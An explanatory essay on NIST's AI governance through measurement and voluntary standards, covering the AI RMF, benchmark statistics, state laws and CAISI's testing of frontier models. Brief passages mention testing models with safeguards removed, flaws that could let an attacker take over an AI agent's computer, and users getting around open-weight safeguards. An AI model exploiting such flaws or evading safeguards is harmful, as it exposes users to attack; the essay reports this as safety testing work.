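# NIST's approach to AI governance through measurement and voluntary standards, and its critics

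## How measurement and voluntary standards are supposed to make AI governable

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the national measurement laboratory of the United States. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it is now part of the Department of Commerce. Its scientists maintain reference measurements, run research laboratories and help industry write technical standards. NIST cannot license an AI model, order a company to withdraw one or fine anybody for releasing it, because it is not a regulator.

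NIST's approach to artificial intelligence follows from that position. It tries to improve how people measure AI systems, helps companies and other interested parties agree on voluntary standards, and relies on others to adopt them. Since 2023 it has also housed a small center that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) by agreement with their developers. Some critics want the tests to carry legal force, while others fear that voluntary guidance will become mandatory.

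### The mandate and the center's names

NIST's duties on AI come mainly from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, whose provisions on the agency are codified at 15 U.S.C. 278h-1. Under these provisions, NIST supports standards, guidelines and methods for trustworthy AI, and had to produce a framework for managing risk. It published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023, which the House Science Committee (2026) described in a hearing charter as voluntary. NIST's role in coordinating standards within the federal government is older. *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Elham Tabassi's testimony to two House subcommittees in autumn 2023, traced that role to the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act and NIST's founding statute. Tabassi led the agency's program on trustworthy AI at the time.

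In 2023 the Biden administration set up the center that tests frontier models, calling it the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) announced that the center would stay inside NIST and be industry's main government contact for AI testing. According to NIST, the seventeen tasks that President Trump's AI Action Plan gave the center include measurement science and developing voluntary standards.

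In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order of September 29 had introduced the term "super intelligence," and the page for NIST's main AI division, *SI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division*, now uses it too. The term is the president's preferred name for AI in general, not for a more advanced kind of system, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) explained.

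### Why NIST stays out of regulation

NIST officials have presented the agency's lack of legal power as an advantage. Tabassi told the subcommittees that NIST, "as a non-regulatory agency", prided itself on its partnerships with the public and private sectors, and that working openly produces resources that are "trusted and, therefore, widely used". A company has less to fear from telling NIST about its problems than from telling a regulator, though Tabassi did not say this directly.

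Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of AISI, gave a different reason in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the transcript of an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Kelly said the institute was not a regulator because frontier models were "so new and so dynamic" that it had to be nimble. Existing regulators already had powers over AI in lending or hiring. Kelly also thought that industry had "a real incentive to get this right", since an accident could hold back innovation. The interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked why the government needs its own laboratory if companies already want safety. Kelly answered that the stakes were very high, that government agencies have expertise on cyberattacks and biological risks, and that somebody had to supply common best practices because companies, research institutions and nonprofits were all putting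 out different ones.

Kelly's argument is about timing: rules written in 2024 might have fixed immature tests in law. It leaves open what should happen once the tests are good. Trump administration officials object to regulation more broadly, and avoiding it, which Kelly had offered as a way to move quickly, has become a policy goal in its own right. In a statement on the 2025 renaming, printed by CDO Magazine, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. In a 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the president credited US leadership in AI partly to the refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page also lists, among the center's present duties, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation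 of American technologies by foreign governments".

### The chain from measurement to less harm

NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, from May 2024, gave AISI two founding principles: that beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and that "AI safety depends on science". It listed a lack of standardized metrics for frontier AI as one of the obstacles. According to Kelly, "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation." The AI division now puts adoption first, with the stated purpose of speeding the development and adoption of AI by strengthening trust through measurement, testing, guidance and standards.

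Together, these statements form a theory of change, an explicit account of how an activity leads step by step to a goal. Each step requires someone to act and to have a reason for doing so.

| Link | Who must act | Why they might |
|---|---|---|
| Valid measurements | NIST scientists, developers' own evaluators, outside testers | Public money pays for NIST's work; developers want to know how good their products are |
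| Shared terms and tests | The same people, plus buyers of AI | Common tests make products cheaper to compare |
| Consensus standards | Companies, academics, civil society and governments in standards bodies | Members can shape a document that their competitors and customers may use |
| Adoption | Companies that develop or deploy AI | Customer demand, contracts, government procurement, fear of liability, or a law |
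| Conformity assessment (checking by test, audit or certification) | Laboratories, auditors, certifiers | A buyer, insurer or regulator asks for proof |
| Justified trust | Buyers, users, the public | They can see credible results |
| Less harm | Developers and deployers, who must fix or hold back a system that does badly | The same pressures as for adoption |

NIST can do much of the work in the first two rows and help with the third, but from adoption onward it relies on other people having reasons to act.

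The shift in goal from safety to adoption also matters for the lower rows of the table, because good measurement can reduce trust as well as raise it. If testers find that a model gives dangerous help to amateurs, justified trust in it falls, and slower adoption may be the right response. Officials whose goal is adoption have less reason to welcome that finding than officials whose goal is safety.

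### What a valid measurement requires

The government's own testers have made the case for starting with measurement, which rests on the poor state of AI testing. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on CAISI's research blog, says that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid. It adds that some published results omit error bars and that many lack a human baseline.

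In a hypothetical case, a developer gives a model 100 software security tasks, and the model solves 80. A rival company then announces that its own model solved 84.

If the 100 tasks are a random sample from a much larger stock of similar tasks, the standard error of the first score is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 72 to 88, which includes the rival's 84. The rival's score also has an error, so a proper comparison uses the gap between the scores, which is 4 points with a standard error of about 5.4 if each model faces a separate sample. Using the same 100 tasks for both would help, but not enough. Even if the rival solved everything the first model solved and four more tasks, chance could explain the result. When two equally good models disagree on four tasks, one of them wins all four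 one time in eight. The rival may be better, but 100 tasks cannot establish it. With separate samples, it would take about 700 tasks per model to distinguish a gap of this size from chance.

NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes a February 2026 publication on the statistics of AI tests, distinguishes two things a test score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a benchmark, a standardized test for AI. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of it have wider uncertainty intervals because the choice of questions is partly luck. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the test cannot show whether they differ in generalized accuracy. Buyers usually care about generalized accuracy, since their customers will not ask the exact questions on the test.

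Average scores also don't show how consistently a model answers the same question. The NIST team analyzed results from 22 frontier models and found two groups of questions, one about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid, on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. Across repeated attempts at the same question, the models were more consistent on the table questions than on the logic questions, a difference that matters to anyone who wants to rely on a model.

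Adding tasks narrows the interval but doesn't improve construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its users say it measures. The 100 security tasks might be tidy exercises, while real work involves huge, badly documented programs. The answers might also have been in the model's training data, in which case the score partly reflects memory. Keller and colleagues give an example from mathematics, where evaluators record accuracy at answering problems and then make claims about mathematical reasoning. NIST's statisticians found a related problem in GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

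FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described a recent attempt at better measurement. The testing company Scale AI built DualChem under a research agreement with the center. The benchmark has 600 questions about dual-use chemistry, which could serve good or bad ends. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. The best answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they had recognized a question as dual-use. Max Fenkell of Scale stressed that the questions had to be new to the models and stay out of circulation, because models overfit to widely distributed tests.

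Keeping test questions secret helps against memorization, but a model that can answer chemistry questions may not be able to help a novice make something dangerous. Evaluators call that help "uplift", and the direct way to measure it is to compare people who have the model with people who do not. The center's guidance on measuring uplift is still a draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened for comment on November 24, with a deadline of February 22. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said in January 2026 that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" even for ordinary automated benchmarks.

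Keller and colleagues also list as an open question how well pre-release tests predict a model's risks and effects after release. This may be the most important gap for frontier models. It supports Kelly's worry about writing rules too early, but it weakens voluntary standards just as much, since they would rest on the same tests.

### How a test becomes a consensus standard

Julia Lane, an emerita professor at New York University, wrote *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (2026) for NIST. The report starts from the usual international definition of a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial points from any important interested party, so a unanimous vote is not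 required.

Private organizations lead standards development in the United States. Internationally, the main AI committee is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Participation takes staff time, which a large developer can spare more easily than a small company or a civil-rights group. The committee has also done little work on the topics NIST's argument most depends on. Lane cites an earlier NIST finding that relatively few SC 42 projects had focused on measurement and that none dealt with monitoring the effects of deployed AI systems on society.

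NIST tries to fill this gap with help from outside organizations, through a consortium. Kelly counted 280 members in July 2024, from frontier developers, other industries, universities and civil society. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, explain that the AI Safety Institute Consortium has become the NIST AI Consortium, with a wider remit that includes investment and "economically beneficial adoption". Only organizations can join, by signing a research agreement. NIST has planned six task groups, on subjects from chemical and biological security to standard templates for documenting models.

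One group works on a "zero draft" about testing AI systems. A zero draft is a preliminary version of a standard, as complete as its contributors can make it, that NIST submits to a private-sector standards committee. Starting from a developed text should save the committee time in a field where standards lag behind the technology, though NIST cannot make the committee accept the draft.

The agreement also limits members to one approved statement about the consortium, and NIST asks them to submit any op-ed for clearance. This is presumably meant partly to stop companies from advertising a government endorsement, since the approved statement includes a disclaimer that NIST endorses no product. Restricting members' speech still fits poorly with Tabassi's claim that people trust NIST's guidance because the process is open.

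A standard must also work for many different uses of AI. Under NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation), each organization would assemble tests for its own purposes. A hospital and a bank would each get measurements that suit them, but their results would be hard to compare, and shared tests were meant partly to make comparison possible.

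### Adoption and checking

Lane writes that "a standard is not inherently valuable" because its value depends on adoption. In an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, Lane said that people who ask for standards will get a lot of them, but "that doesn't mean they'll be adopted".

Companies adopt voluntary standards for commercial and legal reasons that NIST does not control. A customer may prefer a supplier that follows a standard, or may require it by contract. Government agencies can do the same, and NIST lists procurement decisions among the uses of its benchmark guidance. A company that ignored a well-known standard may struggle to persuade a court that it took reasonable care. Legislators can also refer to a standard in a statute, which makes it mandatory for the companies the statute covers.

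Market pressure works best when the buyer suffers from the defect. A bank that buys an unreliable model loses money and complains. If a stranger uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the harm falls on people who never bought the model, and its paying customers may not notice. Kelly answered that a serious failure would hurt the whole industry. That is a real incentive, but a weak one for any single developer, because its competitors share the damage to public confidence while the developer keeps all the time it saved by skipping a test.

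Conformity assessment could strengthen the pressure to adopt standards. Most buyers cannot test a frontier model, so they would rely on a laboratory or auditor that can. Lane says a working system of such checks both drives adoption and shows that it is happening. The system needs standards precise enough that a product can fail them, and somebody who asks for the certificate.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national safety standards, according to ABC News. NIST can run comparable tests on an AI model if the developer cooperates, but it cannot prescribe standards that developers must meet. As far as NIST's own powers go, a developer whose model does badly decides for itself what to do next.

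### Whether standards achieve their goals

Lane's report, a contractor's proposal, describes how to evaluate whether the chain works. It carries a disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily reflect NIST's policies. Lane divides the process into inputs (experts' time, existing research), activities (the committee's work), outputs (the published standard), outcomes (above all adoption) and goals (faster innovation, lower costs, trustworthy systems). A standards body controls the process only up to publication, so counting meetings and documents, the easiest things to count, cannot measure a standard's impact. Adoption is hard to observe, and Lane suggests inferring it from downloads, citations, surveys and companies' published material.

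To estimate a standard's effect, outcomes should be compared with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the standard. Suppose faults fall from 50 to 30 per 1,000 decisions at companies that adopt a standard. Over the same period, they fall from 50 to 40 at companies that don't, perhaps because everyone's software improved. The standard's estimated effect is a reduction of 10 faults per 1,000 decisions, which is the fall of 20 among adopters minus the fall of 10 among the other companies.

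Even the estimate of 10 depends on the assumption that adopters would have improved at the same rate as everyone else without the standard. Lane warns about self-selection, since companies that volunteer may differ from those that do not. If the adopters in the example had already hired better engineers and would have reached 35 anyway, the standard added only 5. The estimate can also be too low, because non-adopters may read the published standard and copy parts of it.

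Lane found "very little previous work" on whether standards in general achieve their goals, and even less, or none, on standards for emerging technologies such as AI. Yet Lane later writes that consensus standards developed with their future users "inevitably increase innovation and greater trust", though nothing in the report supports "inevitably".

NIST has some evidence for the early part of the chain. Tabassi cited a 2010 NIST study of the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running series of shared tests for search technology. The study estimated that without the conference, US internet users would have spent 3.5 billion more hours on searches between 1999 and 2009. Shared measurement can evidently speed up a technology's progress when its developers already want to improve what is being measured. Search companies wanted better search, so the study has little bearing on cases where a good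 result costs the developer money or delays a release.

Lane's detailed examples come from data integration, such as matching one patient's records across several hospitals. Errors there are common enough to count, and many organizations do similar work, so an evaluator may be able to find a comparison group. Frontier AI has few leading developers, and the harms that most worry governments are rare and severe. Lane acknowledges that an evaluation may fail because there are too few cases or too many confounding factors, and frontier AI has both problems.

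## The AI Risk Management Framework in use

The AI RMF is a guide for any organization that designs, buys or runs an AI system. NIST wrote it over 18 months with more than 240 organizations, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST does not certify companies that follow the guide. The framework has been out for almost four years, so its use is a fair test of whether voluntary guidance changes what companies do with AI.

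### The four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organization sets policies, trains staff and makes named people responsible. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it tests the system, and under Manage, it decides what to do about the risks. The functions contain 72 subcategories, each of which briefly describes a result, for example that the organization has evaluated fairness and bias and documented what it found. NIST says that the list is not a checklist and that users may choose from it.

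In the framework, NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. It does not prescribe a level of risk tolerance, which is an organization's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, because the right level depends on the use. NIST says organizations should follow any limits a regulator or profession has already set, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance themselves.

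NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, contains one instruction to stop. An organization whose system is already doing severe harm, or poses a catastrophic risk, should safely halt work on it and take it out of use until the risks are under control. The organization itself judges whether the harm or risk is that serious. NIST also concedes that as long as people cannot settle how much risk is tolerable, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some contexts.

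### A hiring tool goes through the framework

NIST names hiring as a possible subject for a profile, which is a version of the framework adapted to one setting or technology. Suppose a retail chain wants to buy software that ranks job applications so that its recruiters read only the highest-ranked ones.

The company starts with the framework's Govern function. Its lawyers list the employment laws that apply, and a senior executive takes responsibility for the decision. Because the software comes from a vendor, someone also plans what recruiters will do if it fails.

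Under Map, the chain records that rejected applicants are most likely to suffer from errors, though they never use the software. It decides how recruiters will oversee the ranking. It also records its risk tolerance, which requires the software to treat men and women at least as equally as the recruiters do now. NIST expects the chain to know enough by this stage to decide, at least initially, whether to go ahead.

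Under Measure, the chain runs the software on 2,000 old applications, half of them from women. The software puts forward 30% of the men and 23% of the women. The gap of 7 percentage points has a standard error of about 2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The women's rate is 77% of the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 80% as evidence that a selection method has an adverse effect on a group, but the AI RMF contains no such threshold. The chain's recruiters had been less even-handed with the same applications, putting forward 30% of the men and 21% of the women, a ratio of 70%.

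The chain should also ask about construct validity. If the vendor trained the software to predict which applicants recruiters had preferred in the past, a high accuracy score means that the software imitates recruiters well, but it reveals little about whether the software picks people who would be good at the job.

Under the Manage function, the chain can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. It could ask the vendor to adjust the ranking, or keep its current method, since NIST wants users to consider alternatives without AI. If it buys the software, it should document the remaining risk, monitor results, let applicants appeal and be able to switch the software off.

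This chain might well buy the software, because it meets the chain's own tolerance. A competitor with identical results might refuse because 77% is below 80%. Both would have used the framework properly and would have a file explaining their decision.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) objects that an organization can comply fully with the framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid, since NIST sets no thresholds or decision rules. Saparning proposes scoring each deployment on five dimensions, including risk and human control, and permitting it only if every score reaches a minimum set for that country and use. The scores would depend on the immature measurements that Keller and colleagues describe, and somebody would still have to choose the minimum. That choice is a value judgment that more testing would not settle, and a legislature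 or regulator has a better claim to make it for the public than a company buying software.

### Generative AI and frontier models

NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions in it. The first risk in a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2024) is that generative AI gives people easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information. Other areas include privacy and false statements that a model presents as fact. Users again choose the actions that suit their goals and priorities.

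For frontier models, this leaves the hardest decisions to the developer. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding profile from the University of California, Berkeley. Under it, developers should at least set thresholds for unacceptable risk, attack their own models to find dangerous capabilities, and track important risks that nobody can yet measure. They should repeat these steps whenever they decide whether to proceed with a major stage of development or deployment. Each task falls to whichever company has much better information or ability to do it, so a developer could not leave the search for dangerous capabilities to its customers.

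The Berkeley profile is also voluntary, and the developer still picks the threshold. Barrett and colleagues hope that careful developers can stay competitive once such practices are normal, but that depends on their rivals adopting the practices too.

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) defends leaving decisions about particular uses to the organizations that deploy AI. A developer knows what its model can do, but a bank using the model knows its own customers, contracts and legal duties, and is accountable for the result. Wang reads NIST's framework as firmly supporting this position, though Wang accepts strong controls on developers where the danger comes from a frontier model's capabilities. But deployers bear only some of the consequences of their decisions. In hiring, for example, a wrongly rejected applicant bears much of the harm.

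### Adoption, and whether it helps

Recent surveys show that many organizations are still at an early stage of AI governance. ISACA (2026), an association of IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 professionals and found that 38% of organizations had a formal AI policy, up from 28% the year before, while 25% had no active policy. Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026), produced with the company konaAI, covered 193 leaders in compliance, ethics, risk and audit. More than 83% reported using AI tools, but only about 25% had a strong governance framework.

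These questions cover AI policies and governance in general, so they do not show how many organizations use NIST's framework. Dhiman calls it widely adopted and reports that US agencies and buyers increasingly treat it as an expected baseline. Users would be hard to count precisely because they can pick a few subcategories or all 72, and the framework has no certificate, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization.

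Organizations can also have a policy without following it. In a survey covered by PPC Land, 85% of organizations could not verify that they applied their AI controls consistently. That figure includes the 15% that had no formal governance and the 30% whose business units each improvised their own. At 29% of organizations, no single person was accountable for AI risk.

NIST has not established whether the framework reduces failures. In 2023 it promised to evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including "bottom-line improvements" in how trustworthy AI systems are. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) page still described this as future work in July 2026. NIST expects mostly better processes, such as clearer documentation and explicit procedures for deciding whether to deploy. Those may well prevent harm, but a company can follow them and still make a bad decision. Comparing failure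 rates would also require records of failures. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 people, lists the sharing of incident information among areas for future work.

NIST's 2014 Cybersecurity Framework is a useful precedent because it is also voluntary and outsiders have reviewed its use. In February 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The federal agencies responsible for them had determined the extent of the framework's adoption in only three. Agencies had taken first steps toward identifying improvements in five sectors and could not describe any improvements in the other eleven.

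The best example of improvement came from 146 water utilities that had asked for and received federal help. Their use of the recommended security controls rose by about 32%. That figure measures precautions rather than successful attacks, and utilities that ask for help are probably more motivated than the rest. The agencies told GAO that they struggled to measure adoption partly because the cybersecurity framework was voluntary. After eight years, the government could not establish how widely most sectors used the framework or whether it worked. The AI RMF may prove effective, but its users will have the same difficulty showing that it is.

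### The case for voluntary guidance and the case against relying on it

Business groups usually defend voluntary guidance for its flexibility, speed, cost and international reach. The claim of flexibility is well founded, because a shop and a hospital can use the same framework, and a small company can begin with the parts it can afford.

The record on speed is mixed. NIST published its generative AI profile 20 months after ChatGPT's release, and Dhiman credits community efforts, not NIST, with proposing a profile for AI agents, which act through software tools with little supervision. Legislators have not been faster. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and in May 2026 it agreed to postpone many of the duties on high-risk systems, including those used in employment, until December 2027.

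A company that sells in many countries saves money if it can use one set of records for NIST's framework, an ISO certificate and European law. Dhiman's paper explains how to build such a set, but warns that a voluntary certificate cannot replace legal compliance.

Companies also worry that voluntary guidance will become mandatory. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a revised draft of a Cybersecurity Framework profile for chip manufacturers. Among other changes made after feedback, the draft clarifies that the profile is voluntary and non-regulatory. The worry has some basis, since President Trump made the Cybersecurity Framework mandatory for federal agencies in 2017.

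Civil-rights groups focus on the people affected by automated decisions. In 2020 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and allied groups published principles for hiring technology that called for notice to applicants, audits for discrimination, and government oversight. The AI RMF partly overlaps with these principles, and its subcategories include ways for affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. But an applicant rejected by the retail chain cannot make it offer an appeal, and has no legal claim against it for ignoring the framework. NIST itself acknowledges that using the framework alone will not "provide the appropriate incentives" that organizations need.

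Representation is harder to judge. At the framework's launch, Alondra Nelson of the White House science office complained that developers often build such tools "without the input or consent of the people whose lives they will touch". MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that Nelson also praised NIST for going beyond its mandate to include civil society. NIST ran workshops and published two drafts for comment. But as with standards committees, an open invitation favors organizations with staff to spare over people such as job applicants, who have no trade association to represent them.

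### What face recognition tests settle

NIST has tested face recognition software for more than two decades. Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily, and NIST publishes the error rates. In 2018 the best software failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches of a large photo database, compared with 4% in 2014. No law required that improvement, but NIST's tests let developers compare their software on a common measure and gave buyers a reason to consider the results.

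In December 2019 the NIST scientists Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka published a study of demographic differences in face recognition. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photos of more than 8 million people. Their most important results concern false positives, which are wrong matches between photos of two different people. In one-to-one comparisons, like those that unlock a phone, many algorithms made this error 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white faces.

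The differences varied greatly between algorithms, and some of the most accurate showed little or no difference when searching a whole database, as police do. This supports the industry's case, because a buyer who reads the results can choose better software.

A police force does not have to read NIST's test results for facial recognition software, and it may search with much worse pictures than NIST used. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after software matched a blurry image from a shop's camera to his driver's license photo. Better software would make such errors rarer, but it would not determine how much other evidence police need before an arrest, or whether they may identify everybody at a demonstration. Many civil-rights advocates worry more about those powers as the software improves, because they object to the surveillance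 itself as well as its errors.

### How laws give the framework force

State legislators have begun to attach legal consequences to use of the AI RMF, which NIST cannot do. Colorado's 2024 AI Act gave companies a possible defense if they followed the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. Dhiman notes that the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

Texas passed a narrower law in 2025. A company can escape liability if it discovers a violation through its own internal review while substantially complying with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. This gives companies an incentive to adopt the profile but does little for the rejected applicant. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. It forbids intentional discrimination, and an unequal effect on a group, such as the 77% ratio in the hiring example, is not enough by itself to prove that.

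California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their own safety frameworks, but it does not make NIST's framework compulsory. Developers must explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices, and describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. They still choose their own risk tolerance, as under the AI RMF, but a developer that breaks its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

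Supervision can have a similar effect without a new statute. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) has written a framework that its examiners use to evaluate banks' AI, including in credit decisions. Like NIST's framework, it includes testing, documentation and monitoring, but a bank has to answer to an examiner who asks to see them.

### The political revision

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) records the instruction and describes a revised version as in progress, which it still was in August 2026. NIST's AI topic page, renamed *Super intelligence*, still listed the existing framework at the end of September.

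The revision's effect will depend on how NIST carries it out. One of the six categories under Govern covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and a subcategory within it recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about risk. NIST's stated reason is that people with different backgrounds can identify problems that others miss. The subcategory on testing for fairness and bias uses none of the terms targeted for removal, so a narrow edit could leave it intact. For the hiring tool, losing that test would matter far more than losing the advice about teams.

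An elected government is entitled to set an agency's priorities, and NIST owns this text, whereas a private standards committee owns an ISO standard. But the instruction is hard to reconcile with NIST's description of the framework as a "consensus resource". More than 240 organizations helped to write it, and NIST had planned to review it with formal public input by 2028. The White House has already decided to delete these topics, so consultation can affect only the wording. Companies and campaigners who contributed because they expected the result to stand now have less reason to contribute again.

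The effects could also reach state law. The generative AI profile's twelve risks include environmental impacts and information integrity. Because the Texas defense refers to the latest version of the profile, if NIST revised the profile, it would change the terms of that defense without a vote in the Texas legislature.

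## Testing frontier models by agreement with their developers

Companies that use the AI RMF do their own testing. NIST's center also tests frontier models, but it needs the developer's permission to examine a model before release because only the developer has a copy.

### What the agreements provide

In August 2024, AISI signed agreements with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release. It also planned to work with its counterpart in the United Kingdom to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

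CAISI later renegotiated both to match Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need this because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of helping an attacker who gets past the refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities.

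A developer has no duty to act on what the testers find, and NIST speaks only of "voluntary product improvements". Some developers still respond quickly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of hearing about them.

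The public learns little from this testing unless the developer or the center chooses to publish. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about tests.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's most detailed recent publication covers a model whose developer had no agreement with CAISI. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released V4 Pro as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI ran it on rented cloud hardware in April 2026 and published the results on May 1. It compared V4 Pro with three American models on nine benchmarks.

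| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
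| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI combined these scores using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success.

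V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 12.5 (3^2.3) times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, but the 95% confidence intervals are ±28 points for V4 Pro and ±46 for GPT-5.4 mini, so the test does not clearly separate V4 Pro from GPT-5.4 mini.

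CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and concluded that V4 Pro was that far behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is a good safeguard against picking tests that favor American companies. It also used two unpublished benchmarks. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench, which is not. Developers may have tuned their models to the public test, though PortBench may also be harder.

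The eight-month figure combines results that vary widely by subject. The formula gives each model a single ability estimate, but V4 Pro almost matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics and scored less than half as well at hacking. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, so hacking, with one benchmark, counted as much as mathematics, with three. A different mix would give a different lag. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks. Clark (2026) reported in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 465* that the UK institute had found that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models was shrinking during 2026.

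The evaluation is useful to buyers, partly because it includes prices. On seven benchmarks, V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. But the evaluation covers only ability and cost, not how safely the model behaves. CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did cover safeguards. CAISI found that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models, and warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

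### The center's year

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the job of CAISI director within days. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that the White House stepped in on Burns's fourth day, a move attributed partly to its antipathy toward Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relayed a similar account from the Washington Post. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cited unnamed sources who said Burns was still onboarding when the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall instead.

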